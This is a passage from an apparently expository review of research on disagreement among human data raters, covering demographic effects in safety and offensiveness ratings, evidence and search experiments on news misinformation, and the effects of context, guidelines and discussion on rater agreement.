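4. Test whether the result could be luck. Keep all the ratings as they are, shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, and recompute the ratio. After many shuffles, count how often a made-up group produces a figure as extreme as the real one.

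Shuffling whole raters matters because a standard significance test treats each rating as independent evidence, and one person's 350 ratings are not independent evidence about that person's group. Because the procedure tests many groups, some will look unusual by chance, so the researchers also report which results remain significant after a correction for this.

These are some of the results for the 350 conversations in DICES:

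| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither age nor gender alone produced a significant ratio. The ratios for Latine raters, White men and Asian women were significant in the shuffling test, but only the ratio for White men remained significant after the correction. White men chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often among raters overall.

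The ratio has the same weakness as the comparison between India and the US. A group can score above 1 because it has a distinct view or because its members are more consistent than others. The shuffling test can't distinguish these explanations, since a real difference in consistency is also unlikely to arise by chance. If men and women differed only in noise, the attenuation formula would predict agreement between them of about √(0.187 × 0.160), or 0.173, and the observed figure is 0.175. So the men's ratio of 1.07 and the women's 0.92 are what one would expect if men were slightly more consistent and the two genders otherwise saw the conversations alike.

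Prabhakaran and colleagues also applied GRASP to D3, in which about 4,300 raters from 21 countries judged the offensiveness of 4,554 social media comments. Geography mattered more here. Before correction for multiple tests, raters in six of the eight world regions agreed significantly more with people from their own region than with people from other regions. North Americans, for example, had an alpha of 0.143 among themselves and 0.110 with everyone else.

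All these alphas are low. Even Latine women, the most cohesive group in DICES, reached only 0.24. Alpha is a strict measure, and the researchers found much higher agreement with other measures. Still, two raters of the same race and gender disagree nearly as much as two raters chosen at random, so most of the disagreement is within groups.

### A representative sample and a worldwide one

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited 1,484 people through samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race. For one of the four tasks in their dataset, POPQUORN, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black raters scored the same comment 0.29 points higher than White raters on average, and people aged 60 to 64 scored it 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Men and women didn't differ significantly. For another task,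 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 emails. Black raters scored them 0.13 points higher than White raters, and college graduates scored them 0.15 points lower than people with a high school degree.

Groups also differed on a task with right answers. In a reading test with 1,000 questions and 459 people, raters with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those with high school degrees, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pei and Jurgens link the differences on this task to unequal access to education, but they regard those on the politeness and offensiveness tasks as reflecting valid views.

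The regressions behind these numbers have no term for the individual rater, so they treat one strict person's 50 ratings as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. The averages may be about right, but the margins of error are too small.

Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with the Reddit comments' scores from an earlier project. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, and they conclude that the earlier scores largely reflect White people's views. Most of this gap could be noise, because some groups' averages rest on few ratings. Each comment had fewer than nine ratings, so in a representative sample perhaps six would come from White raters and one from a Black rater. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29 on this task. If that is the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability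 of 0.71 for an average of six. If both groups' underlying views matched the earlier scores equally well, and the average of six White ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, the single Black rating would correlate with them at 0.66 × √(0.29/0.71), or 0.42. Some comments had two or three Black raters, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) has the widest range of raters. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose, including values and controversies. They rated up to four models' answers to their opening message, each on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

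The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, Mistral-7B rose seven in Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four in the US. However, random samples of 100 people also gave noisy results, with collective preference spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so the regional shifts must contain some of the same noise.

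Differences between groups in PRISM may also reflect different questions, because people from different backgrounds raised different topics. Since participants wrote their own prompts, PRISM cannot show how two groups would rate the same answer. It does contain a few clusters of almost identical prompts, and people's preferences still differed within them. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, but fourteen people are too few to measure an offset between the groups.

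PRISM is better suited to showing who gains when a particular group chooses the model. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by having groups of 100 people pick the model they rated highest on average. Models picked by 100 men from the US sample tended to suit other people less well than models picked by a representative 100. No choice suited everyone, and even the most popular model with the US sample won only 45% of the times it appeared among the opening answers.

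### Why demographics explain so little of the variation

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured the influence of raters' characteristics in ten sets of ratings, on toxicity, politeness, irony and similar judgments. They fitted a model with a baseline for each text and a coefficient for each characteristic of the rater. The characteristics accounted for between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. The figure was 2.9% for offensiveness in POPQUORN and 4.5% for Sap and colleagues' second study, where the variables included attitudes. By contrast, similar variables accounted for 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

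Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, reached a similarly skeptical result with a different method. The ecological fallacy is to assume that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Using 22,360 comments, they trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 raters would label toxicity. The model combined a language model shared by all raters with a separate final layer for each rater, trained on that person's past labels. The researchers then added layers for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also randomly assigned raters to groups of the same sizes.

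Knowing the real gender groups didn't improve the predictions. On a scale where 100 is perfect, predictions for men scored 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones. The corresponding scores for women were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. None of these differences was significant.

It may seem that these results contradict the large gaps in DICES or in Sap and colleagues' study, but they answer different questions.

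Hu and Collier's model gives each characteristic one coefficient for all texts. Suppose conservatives rate half of the posts in a set one point higher than liberals do, and the other half one point lower. The average difference is zero, so the model would attribute none of the variation to politics, although the groups are a point apart on every post. Sap and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern, with conservative raters more tolerant of anti-Black posts and less tolerant of swearing. The election figure is high partly because there was only one question, so opposite differences could not cancel out, and partly because the predictors included people's attitudes as well as demographics.

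A small demographic share of the variation also matters more when many ratings are averaged than when only one is used. In POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, demographics account for 2.9% of the variation and the comments for 29%. Neither explains the remaining 68%. A developer who buys one rating per comment can ignore the 2.9%. But averaging 24 raters with the same demographic profile divides the 68% by 24, reducing it to about 2.9%. With more raters than that, the group's typical offset is larger than the remaining noise.

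Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics add anything once a model has a rater's own past labels. Those labels already reflect what the rater shares with their group, so a null result is compatible with large systematic differences between groups. Demographics can be more useful when the model has no past labels from the rater. In *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) trained a language model to predict how much a text's raters would disagree, and its predictions improved when it also received the raters' gender, ethnicity and education. This is closer to the situation of a developer recruiting new raters than to that of one who already has a hundred labels from each rater.

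Demographics are a rough proxy for the attitudes that drive many of these ratings. In Sap and colleagues' first study, conservatism accounted for about 14 times as much variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts as race did. A panel balanced by race and gender could still be heavily skewed in the attitudes that affect its ratings.

Disagreement can also follow attitudes that aren't political. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that, among people checking labels suggested by an AI system, those with a more favorable view of AI left more of the system's errors uncorrected and were less accurate overall. Few developers ask raters about their view of AI, so this difference would normally go unnoticed.

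### Changing the pool of raters

Developers often choose between pools of raters, such as experts and crowd workers, without considering the raters' identities. When Jha compared these two pools in MultiPref, they sometimes picked opposite winners but ranked six AI models identically. The result was similar in a second dataset, MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and a set of recruited experts picked opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons but also ranked six models identically.

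The rankings were identical in large part because there were only six models. Switching from experts to crowd workers typically moved a model's win rate in MultiPref by 1.9 percentage points. Jha calculates that shifts of this size would change the order of six models 28% of the time, of ten models 86% of the time, and of twenty models almost always.

Random error could explain the opposite winners on individual comparisons, but it is less likely to explain all of the shift in win rates. Each model appeared in roughly 3,500 comparisons, which reduces the random error in such a shift to about one point. The rest is probably a real difference in what experts and crowd workers prefer.

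When there are very few raters, their personal scoring habits can decide a ranking. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyzes a benchmark in which three people rated emojis that language models had chosen to match sentences. Differences in the raters' overall generosity accounted for 22% of the variation in scores, while differences between the models accounted for 0.7%. Leaving out one rater put Claude 3 Haiku first, and leaving out another put it last. With only one rater per viewpoint, it is impossible to tell whether these habits belong to a group or just to that person.

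### What ratings alone cannot show

One problem with small groups is that each item gets few ratings. Suppose ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each of two groups, and three raters from each group rate it. Even if the groups have identical views, their averages will typically differ by about one point. With 25 raters per group, the typical gap falls to a third of a point. A researcher who searches hundreds of items for the largest gaps will probably find some by chance, so a gap found this way needs checking with new raters.

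The second problem is having few raters, which adding more items doesn't solve. If ten people represent a group, their personal habits affect all their ratings, so thousands of ratings can measure those ten people's views precisely and still be weak evidence about the group. In D3, for example, raters who chose "other" as their gender had one of the highest GRASP ratios, 2.17, but there were only 41 of them across eight regions.

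Larger groups would fix both problems but would not explain why the groups differ. Race, age, education and politics are correlated, and people who sign up for crowd work may not be typical of their group. Quality checks can also affect the result. The DICES researchers removed some raters who gave every conversation the same label, which is usually a sign of carelessness, but a few people may sincerely have found every conversation safe.

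These datasets also cannot show whether a difference would remain if raters had better information. A conservative who rates a post in African American English as offensive may not know that a word has a friendly meaning in the dialect, or may know it and dislike the word anyway. A White rater who passes the lynching conversation as safe may have missed the reference, or may think the chatbot's reply does no harm. The dataset would record the same rating in either case, but explaining the word or the reference might change the answer of a rater who had not understood it and not the answer of one who had.

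## Experiments that gave raters outside evidence about news articles

Researchers can test whether a difference between groups would persist with better information by having both groups rate the same items with and without evidence. Resnick and colleagues did this with news articles in March 2020, in the most direct test of whether evidence reduces systematic differences between groups or only rater noise. Overall, evidence seems to have reduced both, but the results varied a lot between types of article, and closer agreement between liberals and conservatives didn't always mean better ratings.

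### The same articles with three amounts of evidence

The researchers used 368 articles from two collections. The Facebook collection contained articles that the company's algorithms had flagged as possibly needing a fact-check. Facebook, which also funded the study, classified 109 of them as political. The daily-news collection contained the most popular article of the day from each of five kinds of outlet: liberal mainstream, conservative mainstream, liberal low-quality, conservative low-quality, and low-quality with no clear leaning.

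Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated how misleading each article was on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three conditions:

- **No research.** The worker skimmed the article for about a minute and rated it.
- **Own search.** The worker also spent up to five minutes searching for supporting and challenging evidence, and submitted the most convincing link.
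- **Shared links.** The worker didn't search, but looked at up to four links from the own-search workers and picked the most convincing. These were the most popular links among liberals, moderates, conservatives and all workers together, so each side saw what the other had found.

Each article received 54 ratings per condition, 18 each from liberals, moderates and conservatives. Raters counted as liberal only if they leaned both liberal and Democratic, and as conservative only if they leaned both conservative and Republican. Everyone else counted as moderate.

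In the table, "party correlation" means the cross-group correlation between liberals and conservatives.

| | No research | Own search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC, all raters | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.510 |
| Party correlation, all articles | 0.819 | 0.876 | 0.904 |
| Facebook collection, political | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Facebook collection, non-political | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Daily-news collection | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

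Both kinds of evidence increased agreement between individual raters and between the parties. To check that this didn't depend on a few articles, the researchers redrew the set of articles at random 500 times. Compared with no research, the correlation between the parties' ratings was higher with shared links in every redraw and higher with raters' own searches in 99.8% of them.

### Was it only a reduction in noise?

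The party correlation must be corrected for noise before it can show that the groups moved closer. Resnick and colleagues did not do this, but their figures allow a rough correction. The Spearman–Brown formula gives reliabilities of about 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95 for the averages of 18 raters in the three conditions. Dividing each party correlation by the matching reliability gives roughly 0.88 without research, 0.93 when raters did their own searches and 0.95 with shared links. Most of the rise from no research to shared links remains after the correction, which reduces it from 0.085 to 0.07.

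If only the noise had changed, the party correlation would have risen from 0.82 to 0.83 with raters' own searches and to 0.84 with shared links. Removing all the noise would have raised it only to 0.88, but the observed correlation with shared links was 0.90.

The correction is approximate because the ICCs cover all 54 raters. They include the gap between the parties, so they must somewhat understate how consistent ratings were within each party, and the corrected correlations are probably a little too high. This error should be largest without research, where the parties were furthest apart, so a better correction would probably make the rise slightly bigger. The calculation also assumes that liberals and conservatives were equally noisy.

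Parallel updating towards the ends of the scale is another possible explanation. Ratings did become more extreme, with many more articles that most people rated 1 or most people rated 7. But given the ICCs, parallel updating could explain the whole rise with shared links only if the total variance of the ratings more than doubled, as it would if ratings went from an even spread over the seven points to almost everyone choosing 1 or 7.

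So the groups probably moved closer together. On the same assumptions, the part of the gap that varies from article to article shrank by about a quarter when raters did their own searches. With shared links it shrank by between a quarter and two-fifths, depending on how much of the higher ICC came from the articles' ratings spreading further apart. Most of the gap remained, and the correlation does not measure any constant difference between the parties.

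The parties disagreed most about the political articles in the Facebook collection, and evidence also raised the correlation most there. The paper gives no ICC for these articles, but its results for panels of different sizes imply values of about 0.38, 0.40 and 0.41. The corrected party correlations are then roughly 0.75, 0.88 and 0.85, so less noise explains very little of the rise. (With 109 articles, the difference between own searches and shared links is too small to mean much.)

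In the daily-news collection, by contrast, the correlation barely changed. It started at 0.83, so there was still room for improvement.

### Why shared links produced more agreement but worse panels

Four journalists also rated the articles, after doing their own searches. To score a panel of workers, Resnick and colleagues correlated its average ratings with those of one journalist. They scored panels of one, two or three journalists the same way, always against a journalist who wasn't on the panel. Comparing these scores shows how many workers it takes to match a given number of journalists.

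| Workers needed to match | No research | Own search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| One journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

Sixteen workers who had each searched alone therefore predicted a journalist's ratings better than three other journalists did. The estimate of sixteen is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 8 to 53.

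Individual workers with shared links agreed with the journalists as closely as individual workers who had searched, with a correlation of 0.52 in both conditions. But in panels of five or more, the workers who had searched agreed with them more closely. Dividing the single-worker correlation by the square root of the ICC estimates the correlation for an infinitely large panel. This gives 0.71 without research, 0.77 with workers' own searches and 0.73 with shared links.

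If two sets of raters are equally accurate individually and one set agrees more, its members must share more of their errors. Resnick and colleagues suggest that this happened because the raters looked at the same links. When raters do their own searches, a misleading page affects only those who find it, but a misleading page among the shared links can affect everyone on the panel. Some of the extra agreement between liberals and conservatives may therefore have come from shared mistakes.

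On the political articles, liberals and conservatives moved closer to each other without moving closer to the journalists. The correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings rose from 0.69 to about 0.80, but a single worker's correlation with a journalist stayed at 0.42 or 0.43. Matching one journalist took 5.8 workers without research, 5.2 when workers did their own searches, and 7.2 when they used shared links.

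The daily-news collection showed the opposite pattern. The correlation between the parties' ratings stayed flat, but when workers did their own searches, the number needed to match two journalists fell from 14.2 to 5.4. Evidence seems to have moved both parties towards the journalists in parallel. From party agreement alone, a developer would conclude that evidence had worked on the political articles but not on the daily news, and would conclude the reverse from agreement with the journalists alone.

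### Dropout and the choice of journalists

Searching is more work than skimming, and more of the workers assigned to search gave up or failed the instructions quiz. Only 28% qualified, compared with 41% in the no-research condition and 39% in the shared-links condition. Those who remained may have been more diligent or skilled, which could explain some of their success. But it doesn't explain why shared links brought the parties closer, because about as many workers qualified in that condition as in the no-research condition. The evidence that shared links reduce partisan disagreement is therefore stronger than the evidence that workers' own searches produce better panels.

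The journalists aren't a neutral standard either. Like the own-search workers, they searched for evidence themselves, so the two groups may have agreed partly because they found the same pages. The journalists were also closer to the liberals: with own searches, it took about two liberals to match one journalist, but five or six conservatives. The data can't show whether this is because the liberals were better informed or because the journalists shared their leanings.

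The numbers depend somewhat on the choice of experts. For the Facebook collection, the researchers also had ratings from three fact-checkers hired for another study. Among raters who did their own searches, it took 2.5 liberals or 6.8 conservatives to match one expert when the journalists were the benchmark, and 2.7 liberals or 4.8 conservatives when the fact-checkers were.

### Searching can increase belief in false articles

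*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports results that look much less encouraging. In five experiments, the researchers asked Americans whether the central claim of a popular news article was true, was false or misleading, or was impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the correct answer.

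In two of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people either to search online before answering or to answer without being told to search. In the other three, the same people answered once, searched, and answered again. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of people who called an article true.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True, low-quality source | True, mainstream source |
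|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +10.5 | +4.5 |
| 2. Before and after, new articles | +7.1 | +8.1 | −2.4 |
| 3. As 2, but months later | +6.6 | +11.5 | about 0 |
| 4. Before and after, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +8.5 | about 0 |
| 5. Separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +23 | +9.1 |

Searching increased belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed theirs to "false".

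In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. People who looked up a false article saw at least one unreliable news site 38% of the time, compared with 15% for a true article. Belief in false articles was higher among people who got at least a tenth of their links from unreliable sites than among people who hadn't searched, but it was no higher among people who saw only very reliable sites. This comparison isn't randomized, because people's own search terms influenced what they saw.

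The researchers attribute this to "data voids", topics or phrases on which a search engine finds little except unreliable pages. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. When people searched for "engineered famine", 63% of their queries returned at least one unreliable site. None of the queries for "famine" without "engineered" did. People pasted in the article's headline or web address in about 9% of queries, and 77% of those queries returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries.

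*Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered study of articles less than 48 hours old, examined whether searching affected people differently depending on their politics. Searching raised belief in false articles by 5.9 points and in true ones by 7.1. These figures are so close to those of the first experiment above that the two papers probably share data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Belief in false articles rose by 9 points among people whose ideology matched the article's slant and by 12 points among people whose ideology opposed it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

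Liberals and conservatives therefore updated in parallel, moving towards a false belief by similar amounts. They could end up no further apart, or even slightly closer together, but both less accurate.

### Why the two teams got different results

The articles were probably not the reason. Aslett and colleagues chose theirs by the same rule used for the daily-news collection and ran their first two experiments during almost the same period, so many of the articles may have been the same.

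Timing is a more natural explanation, since Resnick and colleagues' workers searched weeks to months after publication, when fact-checks might have appeared. But searching still increased belief in false articles in Aslett and colleagues' third experiment, which reused the articles from their second in March and April 2020, just after Resnick and colleagues had finished.

The pool of raters doesn't explain it well either. Resnick and colleagues accepted only workers who passed a quiz on the instructions and a short test of political knowledge, which may have helped. But the fifth experiment also used Mechanical Turk workers and had the largest effect.

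I think the two teams' results conflict mostly because they measured different things. Aslett and colleagues measured how many people believed a false article, while Resnick and colleagues measured correlations, which don't change if every article seems a little truer. In the first experiment, searching raised belief in false articles by 5.7 points and in true articles by 7.2, so people became more trusting overall but no worse at telling true articles from false ones.

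The pattern is clearer for low-quality outlets, which published nearly all the false articles. In all five experiments, searching raised belief in true articles from these outlets more than it raised belief in false ones. A panel could therefore rank these articles better even while more of its members believed the false ones. This fits Resnick and colleagues' finding on the 98 daily-news articles from non-mainstream sites, where the number of workers needed to match one journalist fell from 16.5 to 3.9 when workers did their own searches.

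The before-and-after experiments fit less well. In these, searching raised belief in false articles but not in true mainstream ones, which narrowed the gap between them. People may have been reluctant to revise an answer they had already given, and most already believed the mainstream articles.

Whether raters should search depends partly on how a platform uses their ratings. A platform that ranks articles and sends the most suspicious 5% to a fact-checker needs only the order to be right. A platform that adds a warning whenever most raters call an article false could miss more false articles if it asks raters to search.

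Some of the false articles were also hard for fact-checkers to judge. Their agreement was only 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Do Your Own Research* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues), an earlier version of the paper, reports that searching had a weaker effect on the articles that fact-checkers most agreed were false. Searching seems to do the most harm where the right answer is least clear, which is also where a developer would most want raters to have help.

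### People search for what they already believe

Letting raters search for themselves left the parties further apart than giving them shared links did, perhaps partly because the raters chose their own search terms. Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied people's choice of search terms across 21 experiments in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. In one, 768 people gave their views on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term they would use to learn more. The direction of the terms correlated weakly with people's existing beliefs (between 0.13 and 0.24), and most terms were neutral.

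But one-sided search results could have a large effect on beliefs. The researchers randomly assigned people to search Google for phrases such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Across six topics, the two groups' beliefs then differed by 0.3 to 1.4 standard deviations. To check that the phrase itself wasn't responsible, they showed other people the same page of results about caffeine but told them it came from different searches. Beliefs didn't differ between the groups told about different searches.

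The shared links in Resnick and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem by including pages that both parties had found. But they did no better than raters' own searches on political articles, where they should have helped most if one-sided searches were the main reason for the difference.

Leung and Urminsky also tried to counteract narrow searches. Prompting people to correct for them did little, but people changed their beliefs more when a search engine returned broader results. Scientific American reported that people rated the broader results just as useful as ordinary ones.

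Broader search results would not prevent shared errors if every rater saw the same results. Resnick and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the best procedure is to have raters search for themselves and also consider links that others have found, especially people with different politics. Another possibility is to give each rater a different but politically balanced set of links, so that only some raters see any given misleading page.

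### Which raters misjudge the truth

A developer that could identify biased raters in advance might not need evidence to correct them. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues looked for traits that predict errors. They had US crowd workers judge 180 political statements from the United States and Australia that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. The researchers converted both sets of verdicts to a three-point scale, so a worker's error could range from −2 (far too skeptical) to +2 (far too trusting).

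Workers tended to rate statements as truer than the fact-checkers did, with an average error of +0.33. If workers from both parties share this error, enlarging the panel or better balancing it by party would not remove it.

Workers also trusted people they liked more. How much a worker liked the speaker correlated with the error at 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. More confident workers made larger errors on average, so giving their judgments extra weight could make a panel less accurate.

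Workers did not clearly favor statements from their own party, and neither trust in politics nor scores on a reasoning test predicted the size of their errors. Republicans overestimated truthfulness more than other workers did in older data, but not in the new sample. Workers with a stronger belief in science tended to make slightly larger errors, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This relationship appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other traits, so I wouldn't rely on it.

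The lack of a party effect is only weak evidence that partisanship doesn't matter. A third of the statements came from Australian politics, where few American workers would favor a party. People also often like politicians from their own party, so liking could produce a group offset even though party labels alone did not predict one. The sample was also unusual, since only 302 of the 2,742 people who started the task completed it successfully.

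Draws and colleagues recommend hiding the speaker's name and party where raters don't need them. This would stop raters from favoring politicians they like, but a name can be useful evidence. In the preregistered study by Aslett and colleagues, seeing the source of an article as well as its full text made people 7 points less likely to believe it if the source was low-quality, and 4.3 points more likely if it was mainstream. Hiding the source would have removed this helpful cue. Hiding names makes more sense for statements that raters can check against a public record, such as last year's unemployment rate, than for those they must judge mostly by the source's reputation.

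## Experiments with context, instructions and discussion among raters

Resnick and colleagues compared liberals with conservatives, so their experiment could show whether evidence brought the two groups closer. Other researchers have given raters context they lacked, clearer instructions or a chance to discuss their ratings, but they have seldom compared groups of raters. Most of these experiments measure total disagreement, which includes both rater noise and consistent differences between groups, so a fall could come from either.

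### Unsure raters and opposed raters

Raters may disagree on an item because each is unsure or because they confidently hold different views. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to distinguish these cases and treat them differently.

Their raters marked a range on the scale instead of a single score, from the lowest position they would accept for the item to the highest. An item's ambiguity score is the average width of these ranges. Its disagreement score depends on how much the ranges overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the calculation goes like this:

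1. Take the share of one rater's range that a second rater's range covers.
2. Subtract the width of the second range, which is roughly the overlap to expect if someone had placed that range at random.
3. Add up the results over all the other raters, then average over raters.
4. Reverse the sign, so that a higher score means more disagreement.

Suppose two raters both mark 0.4 to 0.6. Each range covers the whole of the other, so the disagreement score is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. If one marks 0.1 to 0.3 and the other 0.6 to 0.8, the ranges don't overlap and the score is +0.2. The ambiguity score is 0.2 in both cases.

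An item whose ambiguity score is above a threshold gets more context. If its ambiguity is below the threshold but its disagreement is high, it goes to "deliberation", in which two or three people rate the item, discuss their differences in a chat, and write a guideline for similar items. Later raters get the guideline in their instructions but don't discuss the items themselves, so the deliberation results below are about the effect of better instructions. The procedure checks ambiguity first because earlier work had found that discussion can fail when context is missing.

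Chen and Zhang tested this on the similarity of 50 word pairs and the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The context was an example sentence for each word in a pair, or the earlier comment that each comment replied to. For each task, separate sets of 25 crowd workers rated the items with no help, with context, or with the new guidelines. Each item received five ratings in each condition.

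| Change from no help | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the most ambiguous tenth, with context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement on the most disputed tenth, with guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Disagreement on all items, with context | +2.06% | +3.54% |

The reductions in the first two rows were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The increases in the last row were not significant at the 0.01 threshold Chen and Zhang had set in advance; the p-value for toxicity was 0.026. Context significantly reduced ambiguity over all items in both tasks.

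A tenth of 50 items is only five, and the researchers picked those five because their scores were extreme. Some of that would have been luck, so a second set of workers would probably have produced lower scores even without help. This can't easily explain the whole result, though. Guidelines didn't significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous items, and context didn't significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed ones, although the same effect would have lowered those scores too.

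The possible increase in disagreement is more interesting for group offsets, but context can raise the disagreement score without moving any rater's midpoint. Suppose one rater marks a range of 0.3 to 0.6 and another marks 0.4 to 0.7. After reading the context, both become more certain and narrow their ranges to 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6. The midpoints are still 0.45 and 0.55, but the score rises from −0.37 to +0.10 because the ranges no longer overlap.

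Chen and Zhang suggest that seeing the earlier comment clarifies what was happening in the conversation, and that raters can then disagree about what counts as toxic. In one comment from the study, a user told another, "You are an adult", and said to look something up on Google. After seeing that this answered a polite question, one rater may become sure that the comment is toxic and another equally sure that it is only blunt.

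If the two kinds of rater came from different groups, context would have removed noise and exposed an offset between the groups. If they were individuals with different standards, it would have exposed stable rater noise. The study didn't compare groups of raters, so it doesn't show which happened.

The guidelines had no significant effect when raters used them on every item. Some were too narrow to help with most comments, and others were vague. For example, "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic" leaves raters to disagree about what is condescending. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines reduced disagreement but made raters significantly less sure of their own answers, perhaps by giving them more to think about.

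Chen and Zhang also used their existing ratings to simulate assigning each item a treatment based on its scores. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly. At most a fifth of the items had received any treatment, so a large change in the average was unlikely.

### Which disagreements can discussion settle?

In *Judgment Sieve* the people who rated the items never met the people who had discussed them. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had the raters themselves argue, in four stages that began an hour apart:

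1. Each worker labeled ten texts alone, highlighted the evidence and predicted whether others would agree.
2. The software formed groups of three with exactly one dissenter on a given text, and the members explained their labels in a chat.
3. The groups discussed the text again. Each member then privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable".
4. The members saw one another's final choices and said why they had or hadn't agreed.

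In one task, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, using 40 reviews on which five earlier raters had split 3–2. In the other, relation extraction, they decided whether a sentence expressed that a given person had lived or died in a given place. Official guidelines define those relations, and 25 of the 40 sentences had a known right answer.

Schaekermann and colleagues counted a disagreement as resolved only if every group member chose the same label. They analyzed 308 groups, a third of which had lost a member, leaving one person on each side.

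The reasons workers gave for disagreeing were better predictors of whether discussion resolved a case than the task was. With these reasons in the statistical model, the difference between relation and sarcasm cases was not significant, even though sarcasm has no agreed definition. When all members of a group called the case subjective, the odds of resolution were about a ninth of those in a group where nobody did. The corresponding figure was a little under a quarter for a vague definition or for contradictory evidence.

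However, workers gave these reasons after the discussion, and a group may have called a case subjective because it had failed to agree. The figures therefore probably overstate how well a developer could predict the outcome.

Two other predictors are surprising. Groups of three had about half the odds of resolution that pairs had. Groups were also less likely to agree when members wrote similar amounts than when one wrote much more than another. Balanced discussion, usually considered a good thing, may simply be a sign that both sides had something to say.

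After discussion, groups of three settled on the original majority's label about half the time. The other groups switched to the dissenter's label or stayed divided, so discussion didn't just make the dissenter give in. Discussion also made individual workers more accurate on the relation task. Workers who reviewed their labels without discussion showed no detectable improvement, even if they saw that others disagreed. The two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people, but the result suggests that the benefit came from hearing other people's reasons rather than from a second look.

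However, groups sometimes agreed on the wrong label, and this was more likely when workers said that a case needed expertise. When it happened, discussion turned a visible disagreement into a shared error, which is worse for a developer who uses disagreement to find doubtful labels.

The workers reported their age and gender, but the analysis did not test whether discussion narrowed gaps between age or gender groups. In this study, "irresolvable" means only that two or three people still disagreed after two rounds of chat, not that their views followed their backgrounds.

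### Discussion on questions with right answers

Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) achieved larger gains in accuracy in *Cicero*. Their system pairs two workers who gave different answers and lets them chat until they agree or give up. It then pairs each of them with someone else who disagrees. The workers first had to pass a quiz on the rules, and training also taught them to recognize a good argument.

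On 23 hard relation-extraction questions, average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among the 38 workers who discussed the questions. It rose by 6.8 points among the 12 who used MicroTalk, an older method that shows workers one prewritten counterargument and asks them to reconsider. The difference was significant (p = 0.014).

The second task came from the word game Codenames. Workers had to find the one word related to a positive clue but to none of the negative clues. In a practice question, the candidates were "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues were "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues were "corporation" and "speed". The best answer was "card". Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, though the task had only 12 workers and seven questions.

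The transcripts suggest that discussion helped partly because workers could often point to something their partner had missed, such as the rule that a national official lives in her country but a city official doesn't necessarily live in her city. In about 70% of the relation discussions, workers cited a rule by its short name. On that task, 79% of workers' reasons for changing an answer were that an argument had convinced them, and 18% were that they had learned something about the rules.

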